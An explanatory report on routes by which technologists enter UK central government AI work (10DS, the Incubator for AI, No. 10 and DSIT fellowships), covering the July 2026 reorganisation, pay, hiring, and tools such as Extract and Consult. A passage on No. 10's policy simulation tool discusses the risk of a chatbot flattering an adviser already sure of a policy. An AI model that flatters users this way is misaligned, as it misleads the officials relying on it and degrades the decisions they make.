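# How technologists enter UK central government to work on AI: i.AI, 10DS and the No. 10 fellowships

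## The technical teams at the centre of UK government and who they answer to

The UK government has a few small technical teams close to the Prime Minister and recruits engineers and data scientists from outside the civil service to staff them. The data science team in 10 Downing Street, or 10DS, began in 2020 and provides data and evidence for the Prime Minister's decisions. It also runs the No. 10 Innovation Fellowship, which began in 2021 and brings outside technologists into government for fixed terms. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team of about 60, began in 2023 and builds AI tools for public services. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, is a separate body.

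Until July 2026, i.AI and AISI were both part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham became Prime Minister that month and broke up the department within days, so who these teams answer to depends on the date.

### No. 10, the Cabinet Office and the departments

No. 10 is the Prime Minister's office. Its staff brief the Prime Minister, chase progress on the Prime Minister's priorities and run few programmes themselves. The Cabinet Office supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (the committee of senior ministers) and coordinates work across departments. It also provides much of No. 10's administration. For example, an undated Cabinet Office advert for an AI engineer at No. 10 applies the Cabinet Office's working-time policy to the post. Departments hold most of the money, staff and legal powers, and each has a secretary of state who answers to Parliament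 for it. Someone in No. 10 may therefore be closest to a decision but still depend on a department to carry it out. A Prime Minister can move functions and staff between departments without an Act of Parliament, in what officials call a machinery of government change.

Engineers in government build and release software, while policy officials help produce strategies, regulations and bills by studying a problem, consulting the people it affects and drafting advice for a minister to decide on. The duties in the Incubator for AI's *Senior Full Stack Engineer* advert cover infrastructure, data layers and user interfaces, with some user research and support for live services, but no policy drafting.

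i.AI's engineers work on government's own use of AI (AI adoption), while officials elsewhere handle the rules and strategy for AI in the country (AI policy). 10DS falls somewhere between the two, since its analysts build models but give the results to people who are deciding policy.

### A data team in Downing Street

10DS came out of Dominic Cummings's time as chief adviser to Boris Johnson. Cummings had blogged at length about data science and called for "misfits and weirdos" to work in government. In 2020 No. 10 advertised for someone to lead a new team that would use data science to improve decisions.

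Answering a parliamentary question to the Cabinet Office in September 2024, Gould (2024), in *10 Downing Street*, said the team's purpose was to bring the best available data and evidence to government decisions, in particular by advising the Prime Minister, other senior ministers and senior civil servants. The team uses data from departments, other public bodies and open sources. Gould did not mention AI, but listed the team's work as building predictive models, assessing metrics, advising on the evidence base for policy and tracking delivery of the government's priorities.

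The advert drew an early objection from the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. In *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves*, Lloyd welcomed the aim but doubted almost everything about the plan for achieving it. Data science needs good data, and much of what departments held was incomplete, hard to share and stuck in old IT systems. Engineers in Downing Street might clean up the data that reached the Prime Minister, but this would be "a drop in the information ocean". Government had also advertised for a chief data officer in 2017 and a chief digital and information officer in 2019, and had filled neither post. Without them, Lloyd argued, 10DS could become another body whose work overlapped with that of existing ones.

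Lloyd found it unnerving that the information pack for the post did not discuss ethics, given the known biases in datasets and the public's wariness about personal data. The advert's promise that 10DS would offer departments "challenge and feedback" also raised a concern about tone. Earlier work at the Institute had found that red teaming, in which people attack a plan to expose its weaknesses, works best when the critic belongs to the group or identifies with it. Outsiders tend to provoke defensiveness, and relations between Johnson's No. 10 and the departments were already sour.

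The worry about leadership has proved the most accurate. Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade* recounted in July 2026 that DSIT gave up trying to recruit a chief digital officer to lead the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs shared digital services. A series of interim leaders followed until the department's top official took on the role. The posts of chief data officer and chief technology officer changed hands frequently, and at one point five of the eight members of DSIT's management team with digital remits were interim. This is an opinion column, but it laments the end of DSIT, which makes it less likely to exaggerate the department's failings.

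Laura Gilbert, who headed both 10DS and i.AI, partly supports Lloyd's fear of friction. In Computing's *Government tech plans at risk from lack of civil service talent*, she complained that civil servants do not understand technologists because too few technical people work in the civil service. The clash of professional cultures she described could arise wherever a technical team sat, so it differs somewhat from the problem Lloyd expected, which was that departments would resent having No. 10 mark their work.

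There is little evidence on data quality and ethics. Gould's answer confirms that 10DS relies on departments' data, so any flaws in that data carry over into its work. Gould did not describe the quality of the data or any safeguards against bias.

### The Incubator for AI and its moves

i.AI had a forerunner with the same initials. The Incubator for Automation and Innovation dated from 2022 and belonged to the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's Delivery Group. On the Incubator for Automation and Innovation's *About us* page, the team listed among its projects an eligibility checker for the public, which it had built for one of the Prime Minister's priority policies, and small trial apps to save civil servants time. According to the GOV.UK entry *Incubator for Automation and Innovation*, the unit is now called the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence.

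Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, gave the incubator its AI mission in 2023. In a speech covered in ITPro's *UK Government starts to recruit Incubator for AI team*, he spoke of using AI to transform the public sector's processes and pointed to a trial of software that could summarise official documents. He also called AI the "closest thing you have to a silver bullet" for efficiency, Computer Weekly reported. The new engineers were to act as entrepreneurs in residence, looking for services to improve, and to advise on buying and checking AI systems.

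i.AI had close links to No. 10 from the start. In *Welcome to the i.AI*, its head of strategy, Bew (2024), explained that 30 technical experts worked under Gilbert, who was also No. 10's director of analysis and data science. A civil servant came up with the idea for Redbox, the first project whose code the team made public, at a hackathon hosted by 10DS. Bew also promised readers news of early-stage innovations from the No. 10 Innovation Fellows alongside the incubator's own projects, but did not say how many of i.AI's first staff had been fellows. In February 2024 Dowden announced 40 more posts, which would have taken the team to 70. On the Incubator for AI's *About us* page, as it stood on 2 July 2026, the team put its size at about 60 and said that most had come from outside the civil service.

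After Labour won the 2024 election, the new technology secretary set out to make DSIT the "digital centre of government". The secretary of state told MPs, in evidence on the UK Parliament website, that the Government Digital Service (GDS), the Central Digital and Data Office and i.AI would all become part of the department. The transfer was slow. According to the GOV.UK page *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, i.AI became part of an enlarged GDS in January 2025. But i.AI told candidates in a job advert that year that the Cabinet Office would employ them at first and that they would probably transfer to DSIT on 1 June. GDS still listed a Cabinet Office contact address for i.AI in its later roadmap.

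AISI, also part of DSIT, began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute at the 2023 Bletchley summit, according to the official biography of its chief strategy officer, *Nate Burnikell*. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told a Commons committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

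i.AI and AISI were both part of DSIT but had different bosses. i.AI came under GDS, while AISI came under DSIT's director general for AI, whose responsibilities are set out on the government page *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

### July 2026

The reorganisation took several days to become clear, and the future home of GDS was still in question on 21 July, when Civil Service World published *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026). City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'* cites people familiar with the discussions as saying that the plan originated inside the Cabinet Office, which stood to gain from it. No. 10 and DSIT declined to comment.

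The Cabinet Office published the official version, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), on 22 July. Burnham created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC) to house No. 10, a new No. 10 North, and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Responsibility for AI strategy, public sector AI adoption and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. GDS went to the culture department, which again became the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that the minister Ruth Anderson said in a Lords debate that the business department would also take the Sovereign AI Unit, and that AISI would sit in the OPMC.

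Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gave details of a new AI Taskforce inside the OPMC. Its job is to direct and implement the government's AI strategy and to lead AI adoption across the public sector. Lord Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the Prime Minister. The Taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, the most senior civil servant, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet.

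Ollie Ilott runs the AI Taskforce day to day. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported his appointment as director general on 10 August. Ilott was a founding director of AISI, had worked in the Prime Minister's private office, and had been DSIT's interim director general for AI since August 2025. His appointment therefore moved much of the old chain of command on AI policy to the centre. On 23 September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a second link, with Leung also becoming security adviser to the Taskforce.

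Ministers gave two main reasons for breaking up DSIT. One was that technology is the foundation of all industry, culture and public services, so a separate department for it makes little sense. The other was the scale of AI advances, which Baroness Smith, the leader of the Lords, argued requires a "whole-of-government approach from the centre", in a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?*. The model for this approach was the pandemic's Vaccines Taskforce, which was clearly accountable to the Prime Minister.

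Critics replied that the government had separated responsibility for AI from responsibility for the digital systems and data it runs on. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) made this complaint, and the Institute for Government developed it at more length. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, argued that DSIT had been valuable because it considered AI together with other technologies and with the digital strategy that GDS set for government. Narayan now had responsibilities in two departments, neither of which would host GDS. MPs addressed their letter of 4 September, published in UK Parliament's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), to Narayan at both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Dunlop also wrote that such restructurings could cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including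 lost productivity. In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko warned that the upheaval would take 12 months, long enough for three generations of frontier models.

The critics do not fully agree on what a team gains from being in the Cabinet Office. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, attributed the early success of GDS to the Cabinet Office's power, which let it pressure reluctant departments, and feared that DCMS had too little power to do the same. Dunlop pointed out that GDS had struggled to deliver digital transformation from the Cabinet Office, and so doubted that moving AI there would speed up adoption. They could both be right if a central position helps a team gain departments' cooperation but does not fix their underlying systems. In that case the Vaccines Taskforce is a weak precedent, because it had one product to deliver, whereas AI adoption depends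 on data and software spread across every department.

DSIT had problems too. Ball quoted Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, on its low morale and "perpetual restructuring". The Institute supported only part of what Burnham did. Hannah White called the new office "excellent news" in the Institute's *Burnham's OPMC creation follows IfG's Commission on the Centre of Government recommendations*.

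### Where i.AI and 10DS sit now

Neither team appears in the fact sheet of 22 July. Two of the published decisions imply different departments for i.AI. It was part of GDS, which went to DCMS, but it works on public sector AI adoption, and responsibility for that went to the Cabinet Office.

Outside observers mostly took the first view. In discussing GDS's move, Dunlop described it as now including i.AI, and Ball reported that Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of GDS, thought DCMS would oversee the incubator. According to an internal document that DSIT confirmed to Computer Weekly, GDS would move to DCMS with "its product teams", which may or may not include i.AI. Loosemore also said AI adoption would sit in the business department. That fits the official announcement only if he meant adoption by companies, so his account is not reliable on its own.

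No official source settles which department the Incubator for AI answers to. On 30 November 2026 its GOV.UK page still listed it as part of GDS within DSIT, a department that no longer existed. The team kept recruiting. Its *Careers* page of 2 September listed vacancies in London, Bristol and Manchester but named no parent department, so applicants would have to ask which department would employ them.

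Gould said in the September 2024 answer that 10DS was in No. 10, and No. 10 as a whole now sits in the OPMC. The team would have moved with it unless someone decided otherwise, but the government has not published a statement confirming this or explaining how 10DS relates to the new Taskforce.

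## How technologists are recruited, paid and placed

Technologists join these teams either as temporary government employees or on secondment. A secondee stays on the payroll of a company or university, and government reimburses the employer for some or all of the salary. Two of the schemes below cap this reimbursement at £85,000 a year, well below what an experienced AI engineer can earn on a direct contract.

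### The No. 10 Innovation Fellowship

No. 10 and the Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first round, in 2021, around projects that departments had requested. According to GDS's *Introduction to the No.10 Fellowship Programme* (2021), 26 departments and agencies submitted 46 bids, and five succeeded. No. 10 and GDS planned to hire about ten people for 12 months, with a possible second year, as deputy directors, the most junior grade in the senior civil service. *Downing Street fellowship hopes to lure 'top tech talent' to Whitehall* (Trendall, 2021) gave the salary as £85,000. Candidates had less than three weeks to apply, and short talks and interviews followed in April. They could take unpaid leave from their employers, but secondments were possible only for "exceptional candidates".

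Seven fellows started, and the UK government's *Introducing the Number 10 Innovation Fellows* (2021) lists posts in the Foreign Office, the Department for Education, the health service's digital unit and the Joint Biosecurity Centre. The Ministry of Defence and the Ministry of Justice had also won bids but received no fellows. The group included two startup founders, a Hewlett-Packard scientist with 50 patents, and a specialist in policy advocacy who would struggle to fit any of the more technical roles No. 10 has since advertised.

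For the second round of the No10 Innovation Fellowship, No. 10 and the Cabinet Office looked mainly for specialists in AI and automation and offered placements of six to 12 months, UKAuthority reported. By mid-2024 the scheme had taken only 14 fellows since its launch, according to its *Meet Our Fellows* page, half of them in the first cohort.

Keir Starmer's No. 10 set out to expand its fellowship programme. *Robots at No 10* (Sylvester, 2025) described a plan for 20 fellows, the first of whom was about to start work at the end of April. By June, No. 10 was offering salaries of up to £200,000, more than the Prime Minister's £172,000, in a letter to a non-profit that organises hackathons (*UK government offers £200k salaries to top tech talent*, Sifted, 2025). The contracts or secondments would last six to 18 months and required no experience of government.

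In its answers to applicants' questions, the No10 Innovation Fellowship gives a typical pay range of £85,000 to £150,000 and says it will try to match market rates where needed. A listing on the Effective Altruism website, *No10 Innovation Fellowship*, gives £85,000 to £200,000, but an AI system generated that text and the top figure may only repeat the 2025 letter. The usual ceiling is probably £150,000, and applicants would have to negotiate anything above it. Fellowships last six to 12 months, usually 12, and do not lead automatically to a permanent post.

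Secondees keep their existing salary, and No. 10 refunds the employer up to £85,000. A company that pays an engineer £130,000 would have to cover the other £45,000. University researchers are less likely to earn more than this cap. Imperial College London told its staff in *Secondment Opportunities in No10 Downing Street for Research Staff* that government would pay for the whole placement, which is true for anyone who earns less than the cap.

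British, Commonwealth, Swiss and European Economic Area citizens can apply, as can some Turkish nationals. A few security-related posts are for British citizens only. People who do not meet the nationality rules may still be able to come on secondment. Everyone needs the right to work in the UK, and the scheme does not sponsor visas. Fellows must live in the UK and may need clearance up to Security Check (SC), the usual vetting level for regular access to secret material.

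Candidates for the No10 Innovation Fellowship email a CV and a short covering letter. Those who pass the first sift have an introductory phone call, then do a technical exercise of about four hours, which they can complete at home and must then explain to a member of the team. The last stage is a panel interview with a presentation, scenario exercises and questions about skills. No. 10 aims to get from the first call to the last interview in two to three weeks. In January 2026 it was looking for data analysts, cloud platform engineers, AI engineers and forward-deployed engineers, who build tools alongside the people who will use them.

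Eoin Mulgrew, who runs the fellowship within 10DS, said in *Rewiring the State* (2026), a talk to AI engineers, that 0.7 to 0.8% of applicants succeed. Mulgrew was also using the talk to recruit, and did not give the number of applicants or the period. If that rate applied to all 20 places planned in 2025, No. 10 would have had between 2,500 and 2,900 applications. The rate may be low partly because sending a CV takes little effort.

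Mulgrew also said that fellows come only from outside government. That seems to conflict with the plan for a contest that Starmer's chief of staff, Morgan McSweeney, ran in early 2025 to find talent in the civil service and beyond. Sylvester reported that 1,500 officials entered, ten passed the maths test and won a place at a hackathon in No. 10, and the best of them were to join the new fellows. Under the rule Mulgrew described, they could have joined 10DS only in a role other than fellow. The contest's pass rate of 1 in 150 is similar to the fellowship's success rate, but comparing the two doesn't show whether officials or outsiders are the stronger candidates, because the first is for a single early test and Mulgrew's figure covers the whole process.

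Where fellows work depends on the job. For small internal tasks, engineers in No. 10 work alongside policy advisers, lawyers and communications staff, often for a couple of weeks at a time. For bigger problems, 10DS lends people to a department or a partner team such as AISI, i.AI or Justice AI, a unit in the Ministry of Justice. One fellow, who had left Harvard and founded a startup in California a few months earlier, was outside Wandsworth prison holding its keys in his second week.

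Mulgrew called i.AI a spin-out of the fellowship and said that fellows made up much of its original technical team. There had been only 14 fellows by mid-2024, when i.AI already had at least 30 technical staff, so he must have meant a smaller, earlier team.

No. 10 recruits fellows throughout the year as new priorities come up, and Mulgrew was still inviting applications in 2026.

### Direct jobs at i.AI

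i.AI hires engineers for longer than No. 10 does, on 24-month contracts in London, Bristol or Manchester. Its *Applied AI Engineer* advert covers four levels of seniority. Pay has two parts, a base salary and a technical allowance, and i.AI pays a pension contribution of 28.97% on the base alone.

| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
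| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 | £12,803 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 | £16,814 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 | £20,721 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £20,721 |

The allowance makes up between two-fifths and just over half of an engineer's pay, so a candidate who applies the 28.97% pension contribution rate to the full salary will expect roughly twice what i.AI contributes.

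Candidates for i.AI have a short conversation, take a technical test at home, discuss it at a second interview and then meet the wider team and its senior members. i.AI may skip some of these stages. Successful applicants must get SC clearance, which i.AI sponsors, and should normally have lived in the UK for two of the past five years. A master's degree or doctorate helps, but i.AI accepts equivalent experience in industry. People can also join on secondment, with different benefits.

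Hiring has been slow. Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025) repeats a Financial Times report that i.AI had 46 employees in June 2025, against the 70 promised in early 2024. It had spent £5 million of its £12 million budget for the year to March. In reply to a freedom of information request, DSIT attributed the underspend mainly to "delays in recruitment". The department then told the newspaper that it did not recognise claims about hiring problems and that finding the best people takes time. The first statement is more convincing because it explains the underspend. A shortage of applicants is unlikely to have been the main cause, since nearly 250 people had reportedly applied for recent posts. By July 2026 the team had grown to about 60.

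i.AI kept applications for a *Lead Cloud Platform Engineer, AI Platform* open until 26 July, several days after ministers announced the break-up of DSIT. Most of the vacancies on the Incubator for AI's careers page that summer were for other specialists, such as a security architect, a user researcher and a product manager. AI engineers who saw no suitable post could register an expression of interest.

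### Pay in industry and the price of a consultant

On a slide in his talk, Mulgrew put the pay gap for digital specialists in government at 35%, and at £30,000 for senior roles. i.AI's allowance closes most of that gap, at least against ordinary employers. The *AI Engineering Talent UK Report*, published by the recruitment firm La Fosse in September 2026, puts UK salaries at £80,000 to £100,000 for a mid-level AI engineer, £100,000 to £125,000 for a senior one and £125,000 to £150,000 for a principal. Pay at all four i.AI levels falls within those bands. Job titles are an imprecise guide, though, and La Fosse warns that employers often label data science and support roles as AI engineering.

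The leading AI companies pay far more. Fudzilla quotes figures from a salary-tracking site that put software engineers' pay at about $238,000 to $1.34 million at OpenAI and $212,000 to $3.7 million at Meta. i.AI cannot come close to that, yet it asks its more senior candidates for deep expertise gained "at a frontier lab or similar leading organisation", so the pay gap is widest for the people it most wants.

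i.AI's average salary in 2024–25 was £67,300, nearly double the civil service median of £35,680 but below the bottom of the engineers' scale. The team also employs designers, product managers and strategists, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

Whether these salaries are good value depends on the alternative. A rough calculation can compare the cost of an i.AI engineer with that of a consultant, but it uses assumed rather than published figures for the overhead and the consultant's day rate.

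An engineer at level 5 earns £105,000 to £115,000, and the pension contribution adds £16,814. If overhead adds a further fifth, the yearly cost to government at the lower salary is:

(£105,000 + £16,814) × 1.2 ≈ £146,000

By the same calculation, the higher salary comes to about £158,000. If a consultant charges £900 to £1,400 a day, 220 days cost £198,000 to £308,000, so hiring the engineer would save between £40,000 and £162,000. The 220 days are close to an employee's working year, which is 222 days after subtracting 25 days' leave, eight bank holidays and i.AI's five days for learning from 260 weekdays.

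However, the comparison assumes a full year of work. Government can stop paying a consultant when a project ends, but it has hired the engineer for two years. On these figures, a consultant is cheaper for jobs of less than about 104 to 113 days a year at the top day rate, or 162 to 176 days at the bottom rate, depending on the engineer's salary. The comparison also leaves out the cost of recruiting and vetting, and the months a post stands empty, which i.AI's underspend suggests can be considerable. It leaves out the value of knowing a department's systems too, which government loses when a consultant leaves. Finally, it assumes the two are equally productive, which they may not be.

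### The DSIT Fellowship and AI policy posts

The routes above are mostly for people who build things, but the DSIT Fellowship placed outside experts in policy teams, part-time, for 12 months. It was always a secondment and had no connection with the No. 10 scheme. The third cohort had 25 places, according to the UK government's *Applications open to bring 25 top tech minds into government* (May 2025).

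For the fourth cohort, DSIT wanted mid- to late-career professionals. Applicants had to be employees of a UK organisation and have a direct tie to one of nine partner bodies, such as a fellowship or an award. The partners included the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade association techUK. Consultants who owned their own companies and paid themselves in dividends were ineligible. Foreign nationals could apply if they had the right to work in the UK. DSIT would reimburse employers for the fellow's time at the equivalent civil service pay rate, so a highly paid engineer's employer would probably lose money.

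Selection was much lighter than at No. 10 or i.AI. Applicants wrote a statement of up to 300 words and then had a "matching conversation" with the host team that required no preparation. After background checks, the fellow and host team designed the placement together.

DSIT (2026) listed 33 placements in its April update, eight of them under AI. One fellow would advise on copyright and another on how AI affects jobs. A third would help prepare legislation for the AI Growth Lab, a proposed scheme for trying out AI products that current regulation holds back. The Frontier AI Fellow, in the Government Office for Science, would advise the chief scientific adviser on where the technology was heading and support AISI-led work on risk. These posts are far closer to AI policy than an engineer's job at i.AI, but a part-time adviser on a one-year placement has little time to see a policy through.

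Applications for the fourth cohort closed on 6 May 2026. DSIT planned to confirm the fellows over the summer and start them in the autumn, but by then it no longer existed. The government has not announced whether the cohort went ahead. If it did, the new fellows would be spread across the departments their host teams have moved to. The scheme is not open to new applicants, and a fifth cohort would need a new sponsor and probably a new name.

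The Cabinet Office was to take over AI policy, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026), and most ordinary AI policy posts will have moved there too. Cabinet Office vacancies on the Civil Service Jobs website are therefore the first place for job-seekers to look. Some posts are harder to trace. For example, DSIT's copyright team belonged to its directorate for AI adoption and preparedness but worked closely with the culture department, so it could plausibly have moved to either the Cabinet Office or the culture department.

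The move may also slow hiring for a while. The Institute for Government said this happened with senior roles when DSIT took over digital government.

### The Open-Source AI Fellowship

In July 2025 Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to place specialists inside i.AI for a year. The specialists would build tools with open-source models, such as Meta's own Llama, which anyone can download and run. The UK government's *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech* lists possible projects, including translation for national security work and tools to speed up planning decisions.

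The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) required candidates to work for a UK organisation on a contract that would outlast the fellowship. The scheme refunds salaries up to £85,000. Meta's money, then worth about £740,000, would pay for at most eight people at that cap, and seven joined. The UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* (January 2026) names five of them, four university academics and a data scientist at the Turing Institute. None of the five came from a technology company, as one would expect when the refund is well below a senior engineer's salary.

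The fellowship is a pilot. Its first placements end around January 2027, and the organisers have not announced a second round.

Meta's role drew criticism at the launch. City AM's *Meta-backed fellowship puts open source in the firing line* reported unnamed critics' view that relying on a dominant company with a poor privacy record is hard to reconcile with the government's wish to control its own AI. City AM added that the state might replace dependence on one supplier with dependence on another, and raised the question of Meta's commercial interests.

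Meta (2025) argued the opposite, that open-source models let government build its own tools without relying on closed systems from overseas companies. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called the fellowship "open, practical, and built for public good". Both were promoting it at its launch, so neither responded to each of the critics' points.

Meta's argument is fairly strong on lock-in. Government can keep running a model it has downloaded even if Meta changes its plans, and the fellows must publish what they build, so other teams can inspect it or adapt it to a different model. The argument is weaker on commercial interest. Meta is paying for skilled people to develop public-sector uses for the kind of model it makes, and it gains goodwill in Whitehall for a sum that would barely cover the pay of one of its own well-paid engineers. There is some protection because the Turing Institute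 sits between Meta and the fellows, and because departments propose the problems. But neither safeguard would stop a fellow from choosing Llama where another model, or no AI at all, would have done the job better.

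## What the teams build and how their work reaches policy

Mulgrew said that when 10DS engineers take on a small job inside No. 10, they first watch how a team works, then design a tool with its members and put it into use. Backlogs in public services are too complicated for a quick build, so 10DS also lends engineers to departments for longer. No. 10 backs those engineers, but Mulgrew warned that this alone does not give them access to a department's data or make its staff cooperate.

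### Three tools inside No. 10

Mulgrew said much of the work in No. 10 is too sensitive to show, but he described three tools. The descriptions are the team's own, and he gave no accuracy figures.

The first tool lets policy teams simulate a decision before ministers make it. In Mulgrew's example, advisers tested changes to Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, to see how they would affect household finances. An adviser who finds that a change would leave some families much worse off can redesign it or argue against it. Mulgrew said that good modelling now informs far more decisions and is available faster.

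An audience member asked about flattery, since someone already sure of a policy could steer a chatbot into praising it. Mulgrew called this a very real risk but said the team had seen little of it because engineers test the models for it before release and coach users on the dangers. Those precautions are sensible, but the small number of reports is weak evidence that flattery is rare, because the people a model flatters are the least likely to notice. The danger is smaller if a conventional economic model calculates the numbers and the chatbot only presents them. Mulgrew did not explain how the tool divides that work.

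A second tool analyses legislation. The Cabinet Office was about to pay an outside law firm £1.5 million to analyse the UK statute book. Instead, one engineer spent a couple of weeks with the in-house lawyers and built them a tool. New laws appear faster than the firm could have analysed them, so its analysis would have needed repeating, whereas the lawyers can rerun theirs whenever they like. A tool like this could change a decision by finding an existing power that makes a new bill unnecessary, or a law that would block a plan. However, the £1.5 million is a full saving only if the tool's analysis is as good as the firm's would have been, and Mulgrew offered no comparison.

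The third tool scrutinises the progress reports that departments send to No. 10. It also checks the record of whoever wrote the report for excessive optimism, too many risks rated amber, and proposed fixes that do not work. No. 10 could use its warnings to step in earlier on a failing project. Staff were using it every day within a couple of weeks, which suggests it is useful to them but not that its warnings are right. The tool also comes close to what Lloyd feared in 2020, which was No. 10 marking departments' work. No. 10 may discount an accurate report because the department that sent it has a poor record.

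### Extract, from idea to every council

The best-documented i.AI project shows the slower way of working. Councils hold decades of planning maps and orders on paper or in scans that modern planning software cannot read. In November 2024 a strategist at the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) suggested using AI to turn them into data. i.AI considered more than 20 possible planning projects and ranked this one first, according to Boring Magic's *Leading AI product innovation on planning.data.gov.uk* (2026). That is the strategist's own account, and it also advertises consultancy work.

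i.AI and MHCLG set accuracy targets and tested the technology before involving any users. Lining up old maps with modern ones was so hard that a planned eight weeks became 12. They then tried prototypes with eight people from seven councils. Many redrew the boundaries the AI had traced, so the team added editing tools. Planners are professionally accountable for the data they publish and need to be able to defend every boundary. The strategist handed the project to another manager in February 2026, and in June MHCLG opened the tool, Extract, to every planning authority in England. That was 19 months after the first conversations.

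When a planning officer uploads a scan, Extract finds the map in it, aligns it with a modern map, traces the relevant areas or trees and converts them to coordinates. The officer then checks and corrects the draft. Extract handles three types of document: Conservation Areas, which protect historic places; Article 4 Directions, which remove some rights to build without permission; and Tree Preservation Orders.

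The Incubator for AI's *Extract evaluation* tested the tool on 413 documents and compared the results with records that people had already made. A draft counted as good if it needed only minor edits. For areas, this meant at least 80% overlap with the human version. For tree orders, at least 80% of the trees and zones had to be close to the right place, which meant within ten metres for a single tree.

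| Document type | Documents tested | Estimated share of good map drafts | Good in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation Areas | 211 | 81–89% | 79% |
| Article 4 Directions | 80 | 40–58% | 39% |
| Tree Preservation Orders | 122 | 58–72% | 56% |
| All | 413 | 59–72% | 64% |

Extract performs worst on old maps and rural areas, where there are fewer landmarks to match. i.AI concluded that the tool is "not suitable to be an automated solution".

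The evaluation puts the time saved at 60 to 80% when the draft is good. For other drafts, i.AI assumed that making corrections takes as long as starting from scratch, which is probably too pessimistic. The overall estimated saving is 40 to 55%. i.AI has low confidence in this estimate because it comes from a few users in test conditions. The test documents were also ones that councils had already digitised, so if councils did the easy ones first, Extract will do worse on the remaining documents.

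Official publicity has been less careful. The Government Digital Service wrote in its roadmap that Extract could do one to two hours' work in under a minute, and MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) put the time at two minutes for some documents. Extract takes an average of two minutes to produce a draft, and checking and correcting a good draft takes another five to 20 minutes.

The UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* says Extract should save the average council about 255 hours. That matches i.AI's estimate for digitising all of a council's 600 or so documents. The saving is therefore a one-off of about seven working weeks, and smaller for a council that has already digitised some of them. Across 348 authorities it totals about 89,000 hours. The press release also says Extract will "slash" the 250,000 hours a year that officers spend checking these documents, but i.AI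 did not measure checking time.

By mid-June 50 authorities were using Extract and had put more than 1,000 documents through it. England has an estimated 190,000 to 240,000.

Augmented Planning Decisions, announced on the same day as Extract and easily confused with it, is a prototype that sorts applications for home extensions and similar work, summarises them and gives the planning officer an initial assessment. Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty are developing it under an £8.2 million contract with MHCLG, and i.AI is working with them. The widely quoted cut in decision times from eight weeks to four is an aim for this prototype, not a result, and is unrelated to Extract's measured savings.

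Three councils began testing the prototype in May 2026. MHCLG said in *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) that it would decide at the end of the summer whether to add nine more councils for 12 months. That trial would run until autumn 2027, leaving little time for the national rollout the government hopes to begin that year. MHCLG also aims in the long term for "near instant processing for routine decisions" and promises that a planning officer will always be involved. Doing both will be hard unless the officer's check becomes very brief.

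### Consult and the rest of Humphrey

Humphrey is i.AI's set of tools for civil servants. The one closest to policy is Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 replies. Consult reads the replies to each question and suggests a list of themes, which policy officials edit and approve. A language model then assigns themes to every reply, and a dashboard shows how common each theme is.

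i.AI measures accuracy with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose) and recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

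Consult's first live use was on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures. It ranked the themes in nearly the same order as the experts, according to the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives its F1 score as 0.76. On the Independent Water Commission's call for evidence, which drew more than 50,000 responses, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other.

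The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the largest test of Consult, which used responses to the Department for Work and Pensions' plans to reform disability benefits. In the first phase, two reviewers checked each of 17,000 answers, and their F1 score against each other was 0.710. In the second, one reviewer checked each of 70,738 answers, and Consult's F1 score against the reviewers was 0.816. The reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged 73% of the time. When they made changes, they added almost three times as many themes as they removed, so Consult is more likely to omit a theme that applies than to assign one that doesn't. It performed equally well on answers from people with and without a disability.

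i.AI concluded that Consult is at least as good as a human process. The evidence for this is weaker than the numbers suggest, because the reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own. The easiest thing to do with a plausible suggestion is to leave it alone, and every suggestion left alone counts as agreement. The median review took 19 seconds. The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes in between.

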